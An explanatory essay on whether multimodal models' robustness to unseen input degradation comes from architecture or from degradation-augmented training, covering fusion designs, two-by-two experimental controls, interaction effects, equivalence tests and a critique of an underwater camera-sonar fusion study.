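# Architecture or degradation-augmented training: what makes multimodal models robust to unseen input degradation

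## The question and the ideas it needs

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of input, such as an image with a caption or a video with its soundtrack, and computes a single output, such as a label, a transcript or the position of a car. Each kind of input is called a modality. These models tend to do well on carefully collected data and worse in real use, where lenses fog up, traffic drowns out speech, sensors fail and people mistype.

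Researchers have two main ways to make a multimodal model robust to degraded input. They can change its architecture, which includes its encoders, the rule that combines the modalities, and any extra modules. Or they can keep the architecture and add deliberately degraded examples to the training data. Many papers make both changes in one new system and compare it with older systems that have neither. When the new system performs better, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

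### A typical result

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) proposed Grace-BEV, an add-on for systems that detect objects around a self-driving car. These detectors combine data from cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, on a shared top-down, or bird's-eye-view (BEV), map. When LiDAR was lost completely, three older detectors scored 0.0 in mean average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 100. With Grace-BEV added, the same three scored between 32.8 and 34.7.

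The two groups differ in both structure and training. Grace-BEV adds new modules for weighting camera and LiDAR information. In the later phases of its training, Zhang and colleagues also removed the LiDAR from a quarter of the examples and the cameras from another quarter. The older detectors in the headline comparison had no such examples. The figures 0.0 and 34.7 alone don't show whether those detectors lacked the right modules or only lacked training with missing sensors.

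Zhang and colleagues ran some of the missing comparisons on one of the three detectors. Under LiDAR loss, the old design's score rose from 0.0 to 12.1 when they trained it with the same share of missing sensors as the full new system, which scored 32.8. The new design scored only 5.2 when they trained it with camera failures but no LiDAR failures. So the design and training with missing sensors both seem to matter here. The training schedule, which the headline omits, seems to matter too, because the new design reached only 4.8 when they trained it in one go instead of in three phases that begin with a camera-only detector. Retraining the old design with missing sensors also lowered its score on undamaged inputs from 66.9 to 56.1, so better-tuned retraining might have raised both that score and the 12.1.

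Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) make a purer version of the confounded comparison in *Repair Before You Fuse*. They froze the parameters of a trained camera-LiDAR detector, inserted small repair modules, and trained those modules on corrupted inputs. Averaged over 20 corruptions at five severities, precision in detecting cars rose from 73.65 to 77.01, but the frozen detector had not been trained on those corrupted inputs. This is the right comparison for an engineer who cannot retrain a deployed system, but it does not show that repair modules make better use of corrupted data than further training of the detector itself. In a side experiment, replacing the learned mixing rule in the LiDAR repair module with a constant mixture reduced the module's gain over the frozen detector only from 1.27 points to 1.10, which suggests that the finer details of the design matter little.

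### Encoders and fusion

An encoder is a network that turns one raw input into a list of numbers, called features, that later parts of the model use. Fusion is the step that combines features from different modalities. Three kinds of fusion recur in this literature.

Concatenation joins the lists end to end, so two lists of 100 numbers become one list of 200. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict which of 64 radio beams a roadside station should point at a passing car. Camera, LiDAR and GPS each have their own encoder, and a classifier reads the joined features. Concatenation has no built-in way to discount a dead camera's features, so the later layers have to learn from examples when to disregard them.

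Attention computes a weight for each modality afresh for every example. In the version that Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, built, the model first fuses the modalities with equal weights and derives a "query" vector from the result. It derives a "key" vector from each modality's features, and scores each modality by the dot product of its key with the query. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights α that are never negative and sum to one. The fused features are

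z = tanh(α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …),

where gᵢ are the features of modality i. With two modalities and scores of 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.88 and 0.12.

A gate does a similar job with a small learned network that takes in the features and outputs the weights directly. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017) introduced an early and widely copied version. The gate in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) gives one weight to the camera and one to the sonar, and the two sum to one. Other gates use a separate weight for each feature or each point on the map. The distinction between gates and attention is loose, but both can change the weights from one example to the next, which is what matters for the present question.

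Papers also distinguish between early and late fusion, but they don't define the terms consistently. In the 2017 gating paper, late fusion means combining the decisions of separate systems. Hosseini and colleagues use it to mean joining features after separate encoders, and use "early" to mean stacking the raw inputs.

### Degradation, and training on it

Researchers fit a model's parameters on a training set and measure its performance on a test set of examples held back from training. Degradation is any loss of input quality, in either set. A simple kind for text is to insert, delete and replace characters at random, which *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) does at five severities. For example, "the film was great" might become "the flim wss grat". For audio, in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues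 (2025) mixed background noise into recorded speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the voice. For images, blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and artificial fog blends each pixel with white. At half strength, fog changes a black pixel from 0 to 127.5 and leaves a white one at 255, so the picture loses half its contrast.

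A completely missing input is the extreme case of degradation, and experimenters usually represent it with zeros. Alam distinguishes between whether an input is available and whether it is reliable. A blurred camera frame is available but unreliable, and its encoder still outputs features of the normal shape, so the model has no clear signal that anything is wrong.

Degradation-augmented training puts such damage into the training set. The recipe of Hosseini and colleagues for one training step runs as follows.

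1. Draw a clean example with its label, here the best beam.
2. Choose a condition at random: clean with probability 0.5, one modality partly degraded (0.2), one modality missing (0.2), or one missing and another partly degraded (0.1).
3. Choose the affected modality at random, and then the type of damage from that modality's list. The camera's list holds noise, dropped pixels, a masked patch, blur, excess brightness, fog and missing frames.
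4. Apply the damage and keep the label unchanged.
5. Compute the error of the model's prediction and adjust the parameters, as in ordinary training.

Examples are corrupted during training, so the data set does not grow. Recipes differ mainly in how they set the strength of the corruption. Hosseini and colleagues used a fixed blur size, whereas Thai and colleagues drew severities from 1 to 3 on a five-step scale and sometimes applied two corruptions to one image. Keeping the original label makes sense only if some evidence for it survives. Multimodal training can therefore use stronger corruption than text-only or image-only training, since one modality may still contain the answer when the other is unusable.

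### Why the design might be responsible

One argument for architecture is that a good fusion rule moves weight to the intact modality. Simple statistics support this. Suppose two modalities each estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂². The weighted average with the smallest error gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ². With equal variances, each gets 0.5. If fog multiplies the camera's variance by nine, its best weight drops to 0.1. A gate or attention could make this adjustment, but fixed weights cannot. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) varies the reliability of each modality separately for models that take images and text, crossing six levels of image blur with six levels of random word replacement to give 36 conditions.

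Grace-BEV partly supports this argument. It has two routes from images to the top-down map, one guided by LiDAR and one independent of it, and a learned router that mixes them. As LiDAR disappeared, the average weight on the guided route fell from 0.81 to about 0.49. But under complete LiDAR loss, the model scored 32.8 with the router and 31.6 with only the independent route, while a plain camera-only detector scored 32.6. Almost all of the gain over 0.0 therefore came from having a trained camera route. The router helped more when some LiDAR remained, scoring 46.9 with the scanner thinned to four beams, compared with 32.6 for the independent route alone.

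The other architectural argument is that a model can be designed to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the answer. *ODF-Net* (2026) is an image classifier whose first stage extracts the orientation of local structure using a fixed rule that training does not change. It later merges this information with ordinary colour features. The paper attributes the model's robustness to this design. The model was trained only on clean images, which rules out one alternative explanation, that it learned its robustness from degraded examples.

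### Why the training might be responsible

According to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), natural corruptions can cut a model's accuracy by more than half if its training included no degraded examples. The case for augmentation is that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its test inputs resemble its training inputs, and training on degraded examples restores some of that resemblance. On this view, an old architecture trained on the same examples might do as well as a new one.

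Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether image models perform better when their training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. They measured the distance between the two in a common feature space and found that closeness correlated strongly with performance. On new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of damaged photographs, the gains from several recent augmentation methods shrank considerably. These results support the augmentation account but also limit it, because they suggest that much of the benefit is confined to damage similar to that seen in training.

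Hosseini and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and trained a concatenation model with and without degraded examples. Degraded training helped most when the LiDAR was missing and the camera was blurred, raising the share of exactly correct beams by 0.32. This gain required no gate or attention module, and they saw no loss of performance on clean inputs. They tested on a single split of the data, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

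The two accounts can both be true. A gate trained only on clean data has had no chance to learn what a bad camera frame looks like in feature space, or that relying on one leads to errors. Alam's working hypothesis is that adaptive fusion needs exposure to changing reliability before it adapts in the right direction. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues take a similar view in practice. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the attention weights, 4,544 parameters in their simpler task, on corrupted data. They did this because fusion and features normally learn together, which hides how much of the robustness is due to fusion. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark for image models, calls architecture and training technique "orthogonal" factors and varies each while holding the other fixed. This is a sound experimental design, but whether the factors act independently has to be measured, usually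 with a two-by-two comparison in which the old and new designs are each trained with and without degradation.

### What "unseen" can mean

How much the test damage differs from the training damage also matters. Sometimes the two are the same. In one robustness test in *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck* (2025), random changes affect 10% of the text tokens in the training, validation and test sets, so a model that does well has handled a kind of noise it already saw in training.

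The smallest departure from the training data is a known type of degradation at a new severity. Hosseini and colleagues trained with a blur filter 7 pixels wide and tested with one 40 pixels wide, and their model trained on degraded input still beat its counterpart trained on clean input. Thai and colleagues likewise trained on severities 1 to 3 and tested up to 5. But Bertin-Johannet and colleagues found that all the models they compared struggled when the level of corruption differed between training and testing.

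A new type of degradation is a stronger test. Kim and colleagues trained their speech recogniser on videos with random noise, blur and objects pasted over the speaker's mouth, then tested it with hands over the mouth and with pixelated faces. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tests every model it compares on synthetic corruptions that none of them saw in training. Some new types are more similar to the training types than others. A hand over the mouth is not very different from a pasted object, for example, and the distances that Mintun and colleagues measured are one attempt to quantify this similarity.

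Sometimes only the combination of damage is new, as when a model has trained on blurred images and on noisy sound but never on both at once. This is especially hard for fusion, because no intact modality remains for the model to rely on. In Grace-BEV's weather tests, both the type of damage and the combination are new. Its training removed one whole sensor at a time, whereas simulated fog, rain and snow partly damage cameras and LiDAR together. Grace-BEV beat the corresponding older detectors in all 25 weather settings, by 1.0 to 7.0 points, but those detectors again had no sensor-removal training.

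The last grade is naturally occurring degradation, where the whole source is new and no experimenter defined the damage with a formula. Many tests only approximate this. For example, Kim and colleagues took real noise recorded in parks, cafés and metro stations, but mixed it into clean speech at levels they chose.

All four grades compare the test with the training that the experimenters ran, which is often only part of a model's training. Many multimodal systems start from encoders that others have pretrained on very large datasets. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that images scraped from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. High scores may then reflect earlier exposure as much as ability to generalise, and the paper offers six purpose-made distortions as a replacement. In speech, the exposure can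 be deliberate. Kim and colleagues started from an encoder whose pretraining already included noisy audio. "Clean-only training" therefore means that the experimenters added no degradation themselves. The model may still have been exposed to degraded data earlier, unless they also trained its encoders from scratch on clean data.

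## The comparisons that separate architecture from training

Let Y(a,t) be the score that architecture a reaches on unseen degradation after training t. The architecture is either the baseline (B) or the proposed design (P), and the training is either clean (C) or degradation-augmented (D). Training each architecture both ways and testing all four models on the same data gives a two-by-two comparison with results Y(B,C), Y(B,D), Y(P,C) and Y(P,D). Headline comparisons usually include only Y(B,C) and Y(P,D).

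The headline gap is Y(P,D) − Y(B,C). Adding and subtracting Y(B,D) splits it into two parts:

Y(P,D) − Y(B,C) = [Y(B,D) − Y(B,C)] + [Y(P,D) − Y(B,D)].

The first bracket is the benefit of degraded examples to the old design. The second is what the new design adds once both designs have trained on them. But one can just as well go through Y(P,C), changing the architecture first and the training afterwards:

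Y(P,D) − Y(B,C) = [Y(P,C) − Y(B,C)] + [Y(P,D) − Y(P,C)].

Both splits are correct arithmetic, yet they can give different shares, because the benefit of the design may depend on the training. The interaction measures this dependence:

I = Y(P,D) − Y(B,D) − Y(P,C) + Y(B,C).

The interaction between design and training is the design's advantage after training on degraded inputs minus its advantage after training on clean inputs. If it is zero, the share of the improvement credited to each is the same whichever is counted first. If it is positive, each adds more when the other is present, and if it is negative, each adds less because their benefits partly overlap.

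Averaging each factor's effect over the two orders gives one share per factor, and the shares still add up to the gap. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. With two factors, each share is the factor's effect in isolation plus half of the interaction.

### Two invented examples

The scores in this table are invented. The headline gap is 15 points in both examples.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
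|---|---|---|
| Y(B,C) | 50 | 50 |
| Y(B,D) | 62 | 55 |
| Y(P,C) | 52 | 48 |
| Y(P,D) | 65 | 65 |
| Effect of training on the baseline | 12 | 5 |
| Effect of training on the proposed design | 13 | 17 |
| Effect of the design after clean training | 2 | −2 |
| Effect of the design after degraded training | 3 | 10 |
| Interaction | 1 | 12 |
| Training's share, averaged over both orders | 12.5 | 11 |
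| Design's share, averaged over both orders | 2.5 | 4 |

In Example 1, augmentation explains most of the 15-point gap, whether it is added before or after the design change. Adding degraded examples to the old design's training gains 12 points, and the interaction is only 65 − 62 − 52 + 50 = 1 point.

Example 2 is harder to summarise because the new design is 2 points worse than the old one after clean training but 10 points better after degraded training. The interaction is therefore 65 − 55 − 48 + 50 = 12 points. The design's average effect is a gain of 4 points, which doesn't match its effect in either case. For an engineer who plans to train on degraded data anyway, the relevant figure is the 10-point gain. When the interaction is large, reporting all four scores is better than reporting any single division of the gap.

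Both patterns occur in real data. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. Domain generalisation means performing well in a setting, or domain, that is absent from training. In 410,400 runs, they tested combinations of changes to the training objective, the architecture and the initial parameters. One convolutional network was tested with the phone worn on a new part of the body. A refined training procedure alone lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points and an added module alone lowered it by 0.2, but the two together raised it by 5.3, an interaction of 6.0. For a second network, a different pair of changes gave −0.7 and +3.6 separately and +2.8 together, an interaction of about zero. These figures come from the best pipeline for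 each network, so they probably overstate the usual size of such interactions. The training change was also not degradation.

Zhang and colleagues came close to a two-by-two comparison of architecture and training with Grace-BEV. When tested under LiDAR loss, the baseline architecture scored 0.0 if trained without LiDAR loss and 12.1 if trained with it, while the proposed architecture scored 5.2 and 32.8. Changing both architecture and training therefore gained 15.5 points more than the sum of the two separate gains, which is nearly half of the total gain of 32.8. The comparison is not exact, because the model that scored 5.2 had trained with camera failures rather than on clean data alone. The scores of 12.1 and 32.8 also don't measure robustness to unseen degradation, since those models had trained with LiDAR loss.

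### What each control rules out

The four scores isolate the architecture only if nothing else differs between the models. Each of the following controls removes one rival explanation.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only training | Trains both designs without added degradation | The new design wins only because of its degraded examples |
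| Retrained baseline | Trains the rival again with the same data, encoders and code | The rival's published score reflects older encoders or other data |
| Matched exposure | Gives every model the same kinds and amount of degraded examples | The winner trained on more damage, or more varied damage |
| Augmentation-only control | Keeps the degraded examples and removes the new module or loss | The examples would have produced the gain without it |
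| Held-out degradation types | Tests on types of damage absent from training | The model has only learned to handle particular corruptions |
| Equal tuning budget | Tries the same number of settings for every model | The winner had more careful tuning |
| Checkpoint selection without test data | Chooses settings and stopping points on separate data | The experimenter picked a version that happened to suit the test set |

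Copying a competing method's score from its paper is the easiest way to violate several of these conditions at once. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) instead reruns the ordinary baseline under its own protocol. It does not accept the published figures of related methods as valid controls, because their tasks, architectures and selection rules differ.

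Matching exposure takes some care because a model can train on many damaged versions of the same file. A network that receives fresh damage on each of several hundred passes through the data trains on several hundred versions of each example, whereas a classifier fitted once to a few damaged copies trains only on those. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, found that their wearable-sensor model's lead in one cohort disappeared when the baseline received 100 corrupted copies instead of three.

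If the proposed method is a module, removing it and keeping the degraded examples gives Y(B,D). The augmentation-only control matters more when the method is a loss that compares clean and damaged copies of the same example. Training with such a loss already uses degraded data, so a model trained only on clean data is the wrong comparison. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) reports the augmentation-only control for ten architectures that classify objects from sets of scanned 3D points.

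The type of damage in the test set also affects how much of the gap is attributed to training and how much to architecture. Given Mintun and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar corruptions, training may explain most of the gap between the same four models on familiar damage, but much less of it on a new type. Because a two-by-two comparison gives an answer for only one test set, it is worth repeating on others.

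Equal tuning concerns hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that an experimenter chooses before training. Researchers often leave older baselines at default values but spend weeks tuning the new model. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, surveyed recent multimodal methods and found that none used the hyperparameter tuning or significance testing protocols they looked for, and only 21% reported error bars.

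The last control in the table, how the checkpoint is chosen, can affect the score more than the architecture does. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and the experimenter has to choose one. In Napoli and Borin's tests with new phone positions, the ten best pipelines that combined all three kinds of change beat ordinary training by 2.0 points on average when checkpoints were chosen using validation data from the training domains, and the same training runs gave 7.6 points when checkpoints were chosen using the test data. A paper that used the test data to choose the checkpoint for its own model but not for the baseline could report more than five points of improvement that its design had not produced. Using the test data is tempting because, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports, checkpoints with high validation accuracy often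 do badly in the test domain. For work on degradation, one reasonable compromise is to reserve a type of damage for validation and keep it out of both training and the final test.

### How the four scores can still mislead

An effect looks smaller than it is when scores are near the top or bottom of their range. If degraded training takes the baseline to 97 out of 100, no design can add more than 3 points, and the interaction between architecture and training will tend to come out negative. A detector that nearly works and a hopeless one can both score 0.0. Chowdhury and colleagues' results show how much the starting score matters. Training that included occluded objects raised the models' average accuracy on an occlusion test by 10.5 points, from 43%. On cutout, a related kind of damage, the models already scored 88% without that training, and the gain was 0.2 points.

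The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the accuracies for BC, BD, PC and PD are 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%. The interaction is then −10 percentage points, which suggests that design and training overlap. But degraded training halves the error of both designs, from 40% to 20% and from 20% to 10%, so there is no interaction on a scale of relative error. Both readings are valid, so a claim that two factors "reinforce each other" needs to specify the scale.

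A similar problem arises when models differ in clean accuracy. Some papers report the share of clean accuracy that a model retains under degradation, which can make a model with low clean accuracy look robust. In one set of Chowdhury and colleagues' runs, a robustness intervention lowered the clean accuracy of an architecture called RISurConv from 89% to 75% and its accuracy on corrupted inputs from 69% to 61%, yet the share it retained rose from 77% to 81%. Comparisons should therefore put absolute scores on degraded inputs first, with clean accuracy beside them.

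Even in the clean column of the comparison, a pretrained encoder may already have been trained on blurred and noisy inputs, which would raise Y(B,C) and make the effect of augmentation look too small. If the two designs start from different encoders, the measured effect of the design also includes the difference in pretraining. That difference can be large. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested recognition of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The best of the specialised methods they trained reached 71.0%, while CLIP, an image-text model pretrained on web data, reached 91.1% with no training on the task. On close-up kitchen actions, however, the best pretrained model they tried scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training. It is therefore sensible to use the same pretrained encoders in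 all four cells, and ideally to repeat the comparison with encoders trained from scratch.

Finally, two runs of the same design give different scores, because a random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Chowdhury and colleagues compared two leading models under three seeds. The differences were +2.2, −0.5 and −2.3 points, and the first and last were both statistically significant but favored different models. The significance tests were sound, but they accounted only for the uncertainty from a finite test set.

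The interaction needs more seeds than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. If each score varies between seeds with standard deviation s, and each cell has n seeds, the standard error is s√(2/n) for a difference between two cells and 2s/√n for the interaction. With s = 1.5 points and three seeds per cell, these are about 1.2 and 1.7 points. An interaction below about 3.5 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

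### Showing that two designs perform equally

To claim that augmentation explains a gain is usually to claim that Y(P,D) and Y(B,D) are about equal. An ordinary significance test can't establish this. It measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and with few seeds or a small test set, they rarely are surprising. Suppose the new design leads by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +6. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a valuable 6-point advantage.

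An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two designs differ by a meaningful amount and requires evidence that they don't. The experimenter first fixes a margin, say 2 points, within which a difference would not matter in practice. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the new design is at least 2 points better and one against the hypothesis that it is at least 2 points worse. The experimenter declares the designs equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2, because each test uses 5% in one tail. A difference can be both significant and equivalent. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the gain is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

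Chowdhury and colleagues applied this test to their two top models in one set of runs, with a margin of 2 points based on the variation between seeds. The difference in accuracy on corrupted inputs was −0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +0.9, so the two models were equivalent on that test set. Rheude and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which estimates the probability that one method is better by more than 1%, that the other is, and that the difference lies within 1% either way. This version can distinguish "probably equal" from "too little data to tell".

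The equivalence margin must be small relative to the headline gap. Equivalence within 2 points means that the design contributes little to a 15-point gap, but the design could still account for nearly all of a 2-point gap.

### A precedent from domain generalisation

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of specialised ways to train image classifiers for unfamiliar domains, such as sketches when the training images are photographs, paintings and cartoons. The natural control is ordinary training, which this field calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and which minimises the average error over the pooled examples from all training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test bed, DomainBed, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and used it to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter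 settings. They repeated the whole study twice with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy when models were selected on held-back data from the training domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across domains, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. Two other selection rules were tested, one leaving out one training domain at a time and the other using test-domain data. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules.

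Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. Such comparisons usually favour the new method, but this one favoured the baseline, which had a larger network than most earlier work, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that the rival methods might gain from the same techniques, so their matched comparison is much better evidence.

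One dataset is an exception to the averages. It contains coloured digits, and the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% on it, against 58.5% for ERM, when test data was used to choose the settings. Without test data, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%, so an experimenter with only ordinary validation data could not find the settings that gave the method its advantage.

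The eight competing methods introduced new training, not new fusion designs, so the study does not settle anything about multimodal architectures. It is relevant because the many gains reported in the literature shrank to almost nothing under equal conditions.

Later work mostly supports the result. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and found that adding earlier specialised methods on top gained only about another 0.5%. Napoli and Borin tested 12 alternatives to ERM, and none was significantly better overall when used alone. Their most successful architectural module, which generates new filters for each input, did produce a significant gain of 1.4 points across datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooled ERM is suboptimal when the relation between inputs and labels differs between domains, and that a model that also uses information about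 the domain can do strictly better. A flag marking a dead sensor is arguably such information, which is a good reason to give both architectures the same flags.

Dong and colleagues carried the approach over to multimodal models, training 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. On video and sound of human, animal and cartoon actions, the best method scored 71.0% and ERM 68.9%, a gap about as large as the variation between seeds. They conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains, but that seems too strong for some of their own data. The best method led ERM by 5.1 points on kitchen actions and 8.3 points on motor faults, although choosing the best of eight after seeing the test scores inflates these leads.

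Training ERM on several domains instead of one raised its accuracy by 7.4 points on the human, animal and cartoon actions, 8.5 on kitchen actions and 27.3 on motor faults. Each gain was larger than the gain from the best change of method. Dong and colleagues also trained ERM with one modality masked at random, a simple form of degradation-augmented training. Accuracy with the video missing rose from 28.5% to 32.7%, while accuracy with both inputs stayed at 68.9%. They reported this comparison only for ERM, the baseline, so it is unclear how much the specialised methods would have gained from masking.

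### Whether a common recipe is fair

Defenders of a new architecture can object that using the same training recipe for every model biases the comparison. Architectures do best with different learning rates, schedules and amounts of input degradation, so a recipe developed on the baseline may put the others at a disadvantage. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* raises a similar objection to DomainBed, suggesting that its random search and misleading validation data may have lowered the scores of many existing methods.

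Dong and colleagues reply that limited tuning cannot have produced their finding because it affects every method alike, including ERM. This is only partly convincing, because specialised methods usually have more hyperparameters than ordinary training, and ten random trials cover two hyperparameters far better than six. The same tuning budget therefore tends to put specialised methods at a disadvantage. Rheude and colleagues tested this directly by tuning one complex method over its full range of settings, independently of the baseline, and their conclusions did not change. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one method.

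The RISurConv results show that the objection can be correct. Chowdhury and colleagues' common recipe introduced damaged inputs and the new loss from the first pass, and in one set of runs RISurConv's clean accuracy fell to 74%. When they phased the loss in over the first ten passes, clean accuracy recovered to 90%, and accuracy on corrupted inputs rose from 62% to 76%. Someone who saw only the first result would have blamed the architecture for a problem caused by the schedule. However, phasing in the loss improved overall robustness for only five of eight architectures and worsened it for three.

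The practical answer is to run the comparison twice, once with a common recipe and once with the best recipe for each architecture, found with the same search budget and without test data. If the two versions agree, the objection is much weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a limited version of this check with their two schedules, and the same model performed best even when each architecture used its better schedule. If the versions disagree, the design may still be worth having, but its advantage depends on a training recipe that users would have to find and pay for.

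## Paired sensors: the same fusion gate trained on clean and on degraded images

Alam's study of underwater robots compares a fusion gate trained on clean camera images with the same gate trained on degraded ones. Because the design is the same both times, the difference in performance comes from the training. The study therefore properly covers half of the two-by-two comparison of architecture and training, which few papers on paired sensors do.

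### A camera and a sonar in a pool

The data set, UMOD, holds 4,000 pairs of camera images and sonar frames that an underwater vehicle recorded at matching moments in a test pool. Alam used a subset with five of the nine kinds of object. The model receives a crop of the camera image around an object and has to name the object. Its task is easier than a real robot's because it doesn't have to find the object first. The mean average precision of an ordinary detector that did have to find the objects fell from 0.702 to 0.028 at the worst level of degradation.

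Two frozen encoders process the inputs. DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, turns the crop into 384 numbers. ResNet-18, an older network pretrained on labelled photographs, turns the whole sonar frame into 512. Learned projections then bring both lists to the same length, giving a visual vector v and a sonar vector s. A small network G reads the two together and outputs two scores, which a softmax turns into weights:

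(g_v, g_s) = softmax(G([v; s])), z = g_v v + g_s s.

A classifier predicts the object from z. The gate isn't told how bad the image is and has to infer this from the features.

The images come in five versions, from D0 (clean) to D4 (extreme). Each step darkens the image, weakens its colours (red most of all), adds murk and blurs it. The murk works like fog, blending each pixel with scattered light. The sonar frames stay intact in all five versions.

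Alam divided the sequence into blocks of 40 consecutive identifiers and assigned whole blocks to training, validation or test. Neighbouring video frames look almost alike, so a random split would put near-copies of the test images into the training set. All five versions of an image stay in the same set.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of objects recognised in each class, averaged over the five classes. Guessing would score 0.2. Sonar alone scores 0.358 at every level.

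| Level | Vision alone | Concatenation | Gate, clean training | Gate, trained on D0 to D4 | Sonar weight in the last gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0.621 | 0.646 | 0.621 | 0.634 | 14.2% |
| D1 | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 13.6% |
| D2 | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 17.1% |
| D3 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.644 | 29.1% |
| D4 | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.375 | 0.615 | 41.3% |

At D4, the clean-trained gate performs worst of the four systems that use the camera, and barely better than sonar alone. The same gate trained on all five levels performs best. Its sonar weight rises from 14.2% on clean images to 41.3% at D4, although the training objective doesn't directly reward this. (In the wearable-sensor study BioSync, by contrast, attention weights failed to track sensor quality.) Alam reports weights only for the gate trained on all five levels, so it's unclear whether the clean-trained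 gate failed to shift weight to the sonar or shifted it and still performed poorly.

### The missing score

Concatenation is the baseline design (B) and the gate is the proposed one (P). At D4, concatenation trained on clean images scores 0.434, or Y(B,C). The gate scores 0.375 when trained on clean images, Y(P,C), and 0.615 when trained on degraded images, Y(P,D). Degraded training therefore raises the gate's score by 0.240, while replacing concatenation with the gate lowers the score by 0.059 when both are trained on clean images.

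Alam never retrained concatenation on degraded images, so Y(B,D) is missing and the interaction, 0.674 − Y(B,D), can't be calculated. If retrained concatenation had stayed at 0.434, the gate would have added 0.181. If it had reached 0.615, the gate would have added nothing. The interaction would be zero only if retrained concatenation had reached 0.674, which is higher than the retrained gate's score. The three known scores are compatible with all of these cases.

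The vision-only classifier was also trained only on clean images, so the paper's headline result, a 33.5% relative improvement over vision at D4, compares a model with sonar and degraded training against a model with neither. If a vision-only classifier trained on all five levels had scored 0.55, for example, sonar and the gate would account for 0.065 of the 0.154 gain, and training for the rest. It seems likely that degraded training would improve the vision-only classifier somewhat, because the better gate still puts 59% of its weight on the camera even at D4. Both missing controls would take little compute, since the encoders are frozen and only a small classifier needs training.

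The experiment supports Alam's hypothesis that adaptive fusion needs exposure to changing reliability during training. It doesn't show that this exposure works only with an adaptive design, which is the claim that matters for choosing an architecture.

There is also reason for caution about the 0.240, because degraded training uses five versions of every image, which makes its training set five times as large. If both gates made the same number of passes through their data, the gate trained on degraded images received five times as many parameter updates. Alam doesn't state the length of training. A fairer clean-trained control would get the same number of updates, although repeating a clean image adds no new information when the encoder is frozen.

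The test set is also small. At D4 the better gate corrected eight objects that vision alone had misclassified. Eight corrections can raise the average over five classes by 0.154 only if at least one class has ten test objects or fewer. One more or one fewer correct answer in such a class moves the score by 0.02 or more. Severe colour loss on its own raised the vision-only score from 0.621 to 0.730, and I doubt that it really helps. The gate's apparent disadvantage of 0.059 after clean training could easily be noise. The 0.240 effect of training is about twice as large as the biggest of these swings, so its direction is probably real.

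Finally, the test images are new, but they are degraded at the same five levels the gate trained on. The closest test of unseen degradation is a side experiment that applies each kind of damage separately, whereas training always combined them. The gate scored 0.564 under severe murk alone, against 0.467 for vision, and 0.714 under severe blur alone, against 0.619. But 0.564 is lower than the gate's 0.615 on the full D4 mixture, which should be harder because it adds darkness, colour loss and blur to the murk. The gate may have partly learned the look of the particular mixtures in its training set, though with so few test objects this is only a suspicion.

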